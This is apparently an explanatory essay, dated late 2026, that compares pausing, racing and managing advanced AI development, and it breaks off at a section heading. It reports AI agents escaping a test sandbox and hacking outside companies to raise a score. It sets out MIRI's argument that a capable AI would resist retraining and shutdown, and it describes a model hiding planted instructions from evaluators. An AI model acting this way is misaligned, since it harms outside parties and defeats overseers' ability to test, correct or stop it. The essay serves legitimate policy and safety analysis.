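# Pause, Acceleration or Managed Development: Which Paths with Advanced AI Could Lead to a Flourishing Future

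## The three paths and what they are paths to

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to surpass people at nearly every kind of thinking, and those who expect this disagree about how fast to approach it. Supporters of a pause would stop before that point, while supporters of acceleration would get there as fast as money and engineering allow. Supporters of managed development would keep building stronger AI but slow the pace through safety work, national law or an agreement between the United States and China. Most people in all three groups hope for much the same outcome, a world in which people do well, but they disagree about which path leads there and how likely each is to end in disaster.

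### The technology in late 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. A few companies lead that work, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their main input is compute, which means specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of slower AI development, splits a laboratory's compute among serving customers, making models stronger and making them safer, which all compete for the same chips. Safety research includes alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity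 test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses even the most gifted people at almost every kind of thinking, wisdom and social skill included, which is how *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) defines it. Nobody has built such a system. However, Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump signed an order in September 2026 telling the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. Federal documents may therefore use "Super Intelligence" for any AI, including an ordinary chatbot.

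In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had resisted mathematicians since 1859. AI systems also write software, including software for AI research. Axios reported that by June, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. This is a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces stronger AI, which can then do further research. Writing code is easier to hand over to AI than deciding what to try next, so the 80 percent figure probably overstates how much of the research runs without people. Forecasters use the term "takeoff period" for the time from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

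### What each path would permit next year

Suppose a laboratory plans to finish training a new frontier model in March 2027.

Under acceleration, the company finishes the model, sells it, and sets it to work on its own successor the same week. Ordinary law and the company's own rules apply. United States policy leans toward this path. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but, in Basu's account, leaves the companies to police themselves. In practice, the companies have been less free than that suggests. Fortune (2026) reported that over the summer Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of another model and split it into restricted tiers.

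Under managed development the laboratory also gets its model, but the model has to pass tests and the laboratory has to observe a waiting period. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has outlined a law of this kind, which would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators who work inside the company. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, his proposal also includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one, and government authority to block training or release. The March model could then start helping to develop its successor in May or June. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day trial version of the wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart,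 according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

OpenAI's leaders want to limit how capable AI becomes as well as supervise its development. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, noted that Altman would let those limits rise as confidence in safety measures grows.

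Under a pause, the laboratory stops the training run, so the March model never arrives. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has campaigned for a pause since 2023, explains in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that systems already on the market would stay in use, most AI research would go on, and only training runs above some threshold of computation would stop. A pause can end on a set date or when a condition is met. A 2025 statement that the institute hosts, with about 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Meeting both conditions could take a very long time.

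The borders between the three are soft. Gan describes four ways to slow a laboratory, all from a research nonprofit named the AI Futures Project:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, with all compute going to customers
- minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research
- a rule that AI research may use only models at least nine months old
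- a ceiling on danger, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with outside assessors as judges

The second of these leaves 5 percent of compute for making models stronger, compared with half in Gan's full-speed scenario, and a laboratory might find that rule hard to distinguish from a pause. A 14-day wait would differ little from acceleration. Timewell, a Japanese site, summarises the same nonprofit's plans, which range from racing at full speed, through spending some of the lead over rivals on safety, to an indefinite halt. The nonprofit's preferred plan, which would delay superintelligence to 2040 through a deal between the United States and China, is well towards the slow end.

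Along the scale, more control usually means less speed, but not always. A government could run a crash programme under military guard, which would be both fast and tightly controlled. A company can also want the power to stop development without wanting to use it. Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, while Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He prefers "pacing", the 2026 term for slowing capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up.

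### Surviving and flourishing

People who debate AI often treat survival as the goal. The technical term for failure is existential catastrophe, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) applies to both human extinction and "an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive". A permanent worldwide dictatorship would qualify even if it killed nobody. But a world could avoid every such catastrophe and still be a poor place to live if humanity kept its potential to thrive without fulfilling it.

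A flourishing future requires more. People have to live well, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and speed up economic growth. Nobody can have used AI to seize power, including governments and companies, and AI can't have seized power itself. People must also still be able to correct their errors. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the British government makes this last condition the first of four guardrails it wants other countries to accept. Under that guardrail, AI must do what people want, and people must be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in.

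The third condition, the least obvious, rules out lock-in, which is a state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to change, even a pleasant one. A generation that used AI to enforce its values permanently would be assuming that it had made no serious moral mistake, and few past generations would have been correct about that.

### State hazard and step hazard

Whether slower means safer depends on where the danger comes from. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard grows with the time spent in a given condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids, where a collision becomes more likely the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect them. Step hazard comes with each move to a new condition, however long the move takes. In AI, keeping a model in use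 is a state, since a misaligned model has more chances to do harm the longer it runs. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a step.

Gan explains the arithmetic with a hazard of 0.01 per month, which is the chance that catastrophe strikes in a given month if it has not struck already. Over 12 months the hazard adds up to 0.12. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent, slightly under 12 because the catastrophe can happen only once. If the laboratory moves to a stronger model at the end of the wait, and that step has a hazard of 0.10 (an arbitrary figure), we can compare waiting one year before the step with waiting two.

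| | 12 months, then the step | 24 months, then the step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State hazard | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Step hazard | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 20% | 29% |

Doubling the time doubled the state hazard and left the step hazard alone. Delay by itself made things worse.

But nobody proposes delay by itself. Suppose that safety research during the first year halves every later hazard, and that the laboratory needs the second year to apply it. The slow route's hazards now total 0.12 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.23, which is a 21 percent risk, about the same as the fast route's. If the step hazard is higher, say 0.50, the slow route is clearly safer, at 35 percent against 46 percent. So people have reason to wait if they think that most of the danger lies in the step and that research can reduce it, but they have reason to doubt that waiting helps if they think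 the research would achieve little. A pause removes step hazard only while it lasts, and state hazard continues throughout.

### From the 2023 letter to the argument of 2026

The idea of a pause reached a wide public on 22 March 2023 through an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. The letter has 31,810 signatures. The institute's staff drafted it, consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. As a precedent, they cited biologists' halt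 to some recombinant DNA experiments before their 1975 conference at Asilomar. Within days, they also admitted that the planned work would take longer than six months.

The laboratories kept training models. Amodei still thinks the proposal "made little sense" at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone much about aligning strong ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He has a point about the laboratory research, though he also has a stake in the question, since his own company would have had to stop training. His argument applies less to the letter's other purpose of getting regulators, auditors and liability rules in place, which did not require stronger models.

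Three years later the pressure came from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins by its agents, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter whose only request was that the United States support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but Amodei did in September, and the heads of rival laboratories backed him. Governments split the same month. At the United Nations, Trump said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", and hours later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an "honest broker" for global standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

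On 30 November Amodei published his outline of a law, and Altman and Brockman published their case for limits. The same day, Burnham published a call for an international compact on human control of AI, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed. None of the three companies' leaders asked for a general pause, although VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models altogether. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules whose fixed costs only large companies can absorb. No new law had followed by the start of December, but that may change after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be more willing to legislate, though the White House would probably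 respond coolly.

### Six questions

People can agree on every definition above and still choose different paths, because they answer these questions differently:

1. How soon will AI surpass people, and how fast will it go from there? If AI research automates itself within a year or two, a law that takes three years to pass is no use. If superintelligence is fifty years off, a pause now gives up a great deal for little protection.
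2. Does extra time make AI safer? The halving in the example above was an assumption, and the case for waiting leaned on it heavily.
3. What does delay cost, and who bears it? Some of the people who would pay are ill now.
4. Would rivals hold back? A laboratory's or a country's lead, the number of months it is ahead of its closest rival, limits how long it can wait alone.
5. Could anyone check that the others were complying, and how long would the restraint last? The term for such checking is verification.
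6. Would surviving the transition be enough for a good future, or could people come through it safely and still end up somewhere they would never have chosen?

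## The case for stopping before superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known case for stopping in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for more than two decades, and Soares is its president. MIRI's technical governance team has since drafted a treaty that governments might want if they were persuaded by the book. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades.

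Proponents of stopping argue that developers can't choose the goals of the systems they train, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would not let anyone correct it. They add that nobody can tell in advance which model will be the first dangerous one. They conclude that development has to stop early and everywhere. Critics reject different steps of this argument.

### Why the goals would be wrong and nobody could fix them

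Engineers shape a modern AI model's behaviour indirectly, by writing a training procedure that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". Engineers can read every weight, but they can't work out from the weights why the model made a given choice or what it would do in a situation unlike its training. So when they reward good behaviour, they can't look inside the model to confirm that it behaves well for the reason they hoped.

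MIRI's *The Problem* compares training an AI with natural selection, which favoured whatever left more descendants. Selection produced people who like sugar and fat, tastes that went with good nutrition before junk food existed. A trained model might likewise pursue something that merely correlated with high scores in training. MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very powerful system to pursue, from inner alignment, which means getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI thinks inner alignment is the more basic problem, because a well-chosen goal is no use to developers who can't instil it.

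The comparison is imperfect. Engineers can test and retrain a model, which natural selection could not do, and MIRI grants that training is much less random. Still, in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems to raise a test score, which nobody wanted them to do. Because OpenAI found out, the episode is better evidence that goals go wrong than that people can't correct them.

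MIRI's argument that AI systems would resist correction starts from what long tasks require. A system that can finish a large project has to keep working towards the result when its plans fail. The chess program Stockfish does this on a small scale. It has no desires, but it looks for a new way to win whatever its opponent does. A competent system with goals in the wider world would treat retraining as a similar obstacle, because a version of it with different goals would not pursue the present ones. It would treat being switched off as an obstacle too, even if it had no survival instinct.

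Developers notice such behaviour in today's models and train it away. A superintelligence could foresee the correction and prevent it, or behave well until developers could no longer correct it. Developers would then have to get the goals right on the first attempt, with a system unlike any they had practised on.

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that the weakest part of the case is the assumption that superhuman intelligence would bring enough power to kill everyone. On this view, Yudkowsky and Soares overestimate how far the technology will transform the world and underestimate how easily people will keep control. MIRI's answer is mostly about speed. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and within a year AI went from never beating the weakest professional Go players to never losing to the strongest. This is good evidence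 that AI won't stay at human level for long, but weaker evidence about how much power it would gain, because Go has fixed rules and doesn't require building factories. Sceptics probably have the most room to dispute the step from intelligence to power.

The third step in the argument is that nobody can say in advance how much computation will make a model dangerous, because developers find out what a model can do by training it and then testing it. Stopping is also harder once a dangerous model exists, because governments then have to monitor how people run every copy, not just training.

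MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments act aggressively and soon. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 percent chance is enough to justify the proposed treaty, because they think no government would accept that risk in any other field. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. The lower figure will persuade more people, but it makes a weaker case for a halt in particular. Someone who accepts it has reason to support whichever policy lowers the risk most relative to its drawbacks, and that policy might not be a halt.

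### What the draft agreement would ban

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already drawn on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to draft a global moratorium. Scher and colleagues set out the mechanisms in more detail, in fifteen articles, and cite precedents for most of them.

Their basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. Models trained with more operations tend to be more capable, so the draft uses the total as a stand-in for danger. Limiting abilities directly would be preferable, according to the draft, but nobody can measure those before training.

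| Computation used in training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Under 10^22 FLOP | Free of reporting and approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, and approved techniques only |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions |

The top limit is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much for its V3 model, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. The limit is meant to leave a margin, since developers' methods keep improving.

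Enforcing a limit on computation requires knowing where the chips are. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, or the equivalent would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect university laboratories but few private individuals. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their present owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

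The number 16 comes from a calculation of training time. In training, an H100 can do roughly 10^15 useful operations per second, so 16 of them need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, while bigger clusters take much less time.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for finding and monitoring them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
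| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The schedule in the last column roughly follows the one beside it, so inspectors are supposed to reach most clusters at about the time the owner could finish a prohibited run. The treaty text is stricter and gives governments 120 days to collect every cluster above the limit. Inspectors would then have the separate problem of telling what the chips were doing.

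Chip factories could keep operating if inspectors tracked every AI chip from the production line to its declared location. The agreement's governing council could also cap yearly production to prevent countries from stockpiling chips to use after leaving the agreement.

A limit on computation would not be enough by itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After two years a developer would need only a ninth as much, so the limit of 16 chips would have to fall below two to give the same protection. An analysis MIRI published in December 2025 suggests that the computation needed to catch up with existing models might fall 60-fold a year. At that rate the equivalent limit would drop below one chip within a year, and governments would have to inspect home computers to enforce it.

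That is why the draft restricts research as well, which the authors call "normally a bad idea". Signatories would have to control or forbid work on four things:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training across many small sites, outside monitored facilities
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

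It would be illegal to fund, publish or teach forbidden research. National agencies would set the penalties, and officials would interview researchers and track where they worked. The proposal presents this as manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. The ban would still greatly restrict ordinary academic work, since much of computer science is about making programs run with less computation.

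### What would stay legal, and for how long

People could keep using existing models, including chatbots such as ChatGPT. Research would continue on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. Developers of self-driving cars, medical tools or safety tests could apply for exemptions, even above 10^24 FLOP.

The agreement would have no end date. MIRI wants to delay superintelligence "as soon as we can, for as long as necessary", and the draft includes a review conference every three years. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence.

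Scher and colleagues leave the details open, but suggest that lifting the restrictions might be justified if the alignment field has been solving its problems for years, experts agree that its methods work on superintelligence, there are strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project would build superintelligence carefully. Governments could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

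They acknowledge that their plan gives up useful abilities and the American lead, would hurt industry and financial markets, could leak secrets through inspections, and creates some openings for authoritarian rule. Because the chips survive, a government that broke the agreement might reach superintelligence before others could stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories would extend the time it needed to a decade or more, but everything else the chips do would be lost. The plan also depends on AI continuing to need a great deal of computation. And if leaders suspected a secret project elsewhere, they might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

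Some of these weaknesses have grown since. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) set their limits by the methods of August 2025, and in the version published in July they still thought the plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". If methods improve threefold a year, then after sixteen months a run of 10^24 FLOP would match one more than four times larger in August 2025. At 60-fold a year, it would match one over 200 times larger, well beyond the run that trained GPT-4.

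The permission to keep running existing models is also out of date. In August 2025 the authors did not think those models could do much to bring superintelligence closer, but by June 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. They had warned that models able to automate much of AI development would require controls on use as well as on training, and that controls on use would be more invasive. A version drafted now would probably have to include them.

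### A halt now, or a pause when a test fails

A much larger group has endorsed a simpler demand, the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can keep it safe and under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's release on 22 October 2025.

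Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists early signatories with little else in common, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. In a poll that the institute released at the same time, 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the present, unregulated course. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't support that conclusion, because people can want both regulation and superintelligence. The relevant figure is the 64 percent who favored waiting, which is still a majority.

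Signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. One of them, writing in Asia Times, calls it a demand for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Both readings fit the text, which calls for superintelligence to be prohibited until it is shown to be safe. But the text doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agree that it is safe, and it sets no limit on the models that lead up to superintelligence. A laboratory could train several more generations of models and still claim to comply.

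The Statement and the MIRI draft both begin with a halt and end it when there is evidence of safety. A conditional pause reverses the burden of proof, so development continues until someone finds evidence of danger. Amodei's proposed law is one example, since it would let the government block training or release. The monthly ceiling on danger that Gan describes is another. A government safety institute, a public body that tests frontier models, could also have the power to call a halt. The designers of a conditional pause have to decide in advance which abilities to test for, what result counts as failure and what has to stop if a model fails.

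A conditional pause begins only if a model fails a safety test, which makes it easier for a company or a government to accept. Its value depends on how good the tests are. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous and that laboratories will train ten more. The chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. If the tests catch nine in ten dangerous models, the chance that one gets through is 4 percent. If they catch half, it is 20 percent. The disagreement over conditional pauses is largely about which of these detection rates is closer to the truth.

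MIRI expects the tests to be poor, because a capable model may notice that someone is testing it. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave a model secret instructions during training, and the model kept them secret during evaluation. The experiment showed that a test can miss deception, but it didn't show how often deception arises unprompted, because the researchers had planted the behaviour. The other objection is that a model already exists by the time it fails a test, so others may copy or steal it.

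MIRI has also held an intermediate position. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends first building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and later using it for a coordinated halt. The draft agreement itself contains a small conditional pause, since its technical staff could stop a permitted training run if they saw worrying abilities emerge.

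### Political will, the enforcer and the way out

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government wants a halt, and events since have mostly confirmed it. Trump has promised to resist attempts to rein in superintelligence, and the company leaders who now favour slowing down still want to keep building. MIRI has collected statements showing that China has been willing to discuss AI governance since 2017, but that willingness is not a commitment to stop.

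MIRI replies that political will is often missing until it suddenly appears, for example after a near miss or a surge of public feeling. In the meantime, the two countries could take smaller steps. They could promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their strongest systems, and warn each other before large training runs. Verified limits would follow. Arms control has usually grown this way, and each step would be useful even if the next never came. The book's companion treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, advises against beginning with steps that let research continue, because the situation may not get clearer before it is too late. The staged path looks more realistic, but it gives up some of the urgency that the case for stopping depends on.

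A worldwide halt would also need a means of enforcement. Under the MIRI draft, sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans would normally come first. As a last resort, a signatory could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips of anyone, including a country that never signed, if it had credible evidence that they were trying to build superintelligence. The draft counts unauthorised training above its limits as such an attempt, so a country outside the agreement could expose itself to attack by training a model that would have been unremarkable in 2025. The attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

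The governing council would review each attack, but it would act only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either country could block a finding against itself or refuse a surprise inspection on its own territory. The companion text has a fifteen-member council with ten elected seats and majority voting. That would restrain the two strongest countries more, but would probably make them less willing to join.

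Scher and colleagues answer mainly that a chip inspectorate is a small danger compared with a superintelligence that obeyed the company that built it, because control might then rest with between one and ten people. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and their draft forbids using an attack to take territory or change a regime. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers an open race, but a weaker one to supporters of managed development, which would also put checks on the companies but would not authorise bombing data centres.

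A halt might also never end. Any council member could veto relaxing the rules, and a government whose rival stood to gain more from a restart would have a reason to do so. The evidence for lifting the halt might be hard to get if showing that alignment works on strong systems requires training such systems. Meanwhile, people would go without whatever benefits stronger AI could have brought, and any chips that piled up during the halt could make any restart abrupt.

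The draft offers some ways out. It exempts safety tests, so researchers could train stronger systems under supervision, and any country could withdraw. Scher and colleagues also argue that it is better to prepare for a long halt and find that a short one was enough, since leaders can end a halt early but nobody can undo an extinction. The asymmetry is real, but it holds only if the people living under the halt remain free to end it. A council that had controlled the world's advanced chips for fifty years might refuse to let them, which would also be a form of lock-in.

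### How much time, and against whom

The case for stopping now depends on superintelligence being fairly close. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* says it would not be surprising if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, but would be surprising if it took more than twenty. If it were fifty years off, governments could wait for better evidence, although MIRI would answer that chips and secret facilities would spread in the meantime. If it is two years off, the treaty may come too late. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years of intermittent talks to reach START, their 1991 treaty on nuclear arsenals, and missiles are easier to monitor than AI development. The plan therefore works best if superintelligence is close enough to alarm governments but far enough away for them to finish negotiating.

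It also assumes that no country can usefully stop alone, so the proposed halt has to cover the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

To stop, rivals would have to believe that nobody can win the race. MIRI describes the race as a coordination problem because no government gains by building machines that escape its control. That is true for a government that accepts the earlier steps of the argument. But a government that thinks it has a 70 percent chance of keeping control, and fears what its rival would do with the same machine, could still prefer to race.

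## The case for moving as fast as possible

Supporters of acceleration give four reasons for it. The first is that technology has been the main source of human welfare, while restraint has a poor record. The second is that somebody will build advanced AI whatever anyone else decides. The third is that the world is safer if a democracy builds it first, and the fourth is that speed can lower the total risk by shortening the dangerous period. A person can accept any one of these and reject the others, and the last two are in tension.

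### Technology and the record of restraint

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that moving fast improves people's welfare. He reasons that an economy can grow by having more people, using more natural resources or getting better technology. Populations in rich countries are starting to shrink and resources are limited, so lasting growth has to come from technology. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value their inventions create. Customers and everyone else get the rest, so a law that slows AI takes far more from the public than from AI companies. Andreessen also calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder.

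Andreessen's main example of failed restraint is nuclear power. Fear of accidents slowed the building of reactors in many countries, which burned coal instead, and coal smoke has killed far more people than reactors have. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that after Germany began closing its reactors in 2011, the extra pollution from fossil fuels killed about 1,100 people a year. Andreessen's argument deserves an answer because nobody can identify these victims individually. People harmed by something a regulator approved come forward with lawyers, but hardly anyone notices when a regulator blocks something useful, so regulators have a standing reason to be too cautious.

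Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and also favours moving as fast as possible, but bases its argument on physics. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posts as Beff Jezos. He argues that life and civilisation spread by capturing ever more energy, that intelligence is their best tool for doing so, and that people should help them. In its early texts, the movement professes no special loyalty to biological life. A future in which machines replaced people and used more energy could therefore count as a success, which is not what Andreessen promises his readers. And even if life and civilisation do spread this way, that alone is not a reason to help them.

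Some people outside the movement share its suspicion of AI companies that ask for rules. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Beff Jezos and MIRI's Nate Soares both signed a statement in November that accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

Andreessen's record consists of technologies whose failures left survivors to learn from them. Engineers made reactors safer after Three Mile Island and aircraft safer after each crash. If a superintelligence escaped human control and killed everyone, as MIRI expects, nobody would be left to improve the next one. A long run of recoverable accidents is therefore very weak evidence about the chance of an unrecoverable one. Restraint has had successes too. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused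 thousands of birth defects in countries that allowed it. The record is a good reason to count the deaths that delay causes, as Nick Bostrom's 2026 model of AI timing tries to do, but it doesn't support a general rule against delay.

### If somebody will build it anyway

In 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Their essay that year, *The Future of AI Is Already Written*, compares civilisation to a stream running down a valley, which goes where the ground allows. Their evidence is that inventions tend to arrive once their prerequisites exist, often in several places at once. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ten years later, Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium, so the world would have had cheap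 aluminium at almost exactly the same time without Hall.

AI that could do all work would be worth trillions of dollars a year, and a country that refused it would fall behind its neighbours. So Mechanize's founders conclude that people can choose only whether to bring full automation about themselves or wait for others to do it. They would rather have the benefits sooner. (Their company would also profit.)

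Even if superintelligence is inevitable, its timing and who builds it remain open, and supporters of a pause or of managed development want to influence both. If alignment needs five more years of research, a five-year delay could decide whether the outcome is good.

The historical examples also come from fields where nobody was trying to prevent the invention. Hall worked in a woodshed with homemade batteries, but a frontier laboratory needs a data centre full of chips that very few companies can make, which gives governments something to control. Governments have also held back some technologies. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, dozens of countries banned human cloning, and nobody has credibly reported cloning a person.

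Mechanize's best reply is that a cloned person offers hardly any profit or military power, while AI offers plenty of both. That seems right, and it means that holding back AI would be much harder than holding back cloning, though not impossible. Predicting that superintelligence is inevitable can also help bring it about, because an executive who is sure that somebody else will build it has a strong reason to build it first.

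### A democratic lead as a safeguard

The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race* (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The simplest reason to want to win is national advantage, since the country with the strongest AI can expect the strongest economy and armed forces. People outside the United States have no particular reason to care about American advantage.

Advocates of moving fast do have reason to care about lock-in. *AI acceleration*, an article in a newsletter that favours faster growth, describes the fear that an authoritarian government, particularly China's, could reach superintelligence first. It links this fear to what the philosopher Toby Ord calls a "world in chains", in which a global totalitarian regime uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. With no internal or external enemies left, such a regime might never fall. On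 this view, an American slowdown that let China overtake would reduce one existential risk but increase another.

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is a domestic version of the worry about concentrated power. According to VandeHei and Allen, he thinks Amodei's plan "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses now build. Safety advocates answer that small models which anyone can download and alter carry their own dangers. A law could exempt models trained with less than a certain amount of compute. That would address Sacks's objection about small models, but a start-up trying to become a frontier laboratory would still have to pay for audits and assessments.

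A lead in AI is a safeguard only if the leader can control the systems it builds. A misaligned superintelligence trained in California would be no more accountable to American voters than one trained in Hangzhou. So the argument assumes that developers will solve alignment, or nearly solve it, while racing, which is the main point in dispute.

The case for speed also assumes that a democratic country would keep its AI under democratic control. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with members including Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). All three are in the executive branch. If AI gave that branch or a company overwhelming power, elections and courts would protect people only if they could still constrain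 it. An American lead may well be better than a Chinese one without solving this problem.

### The White House Accord

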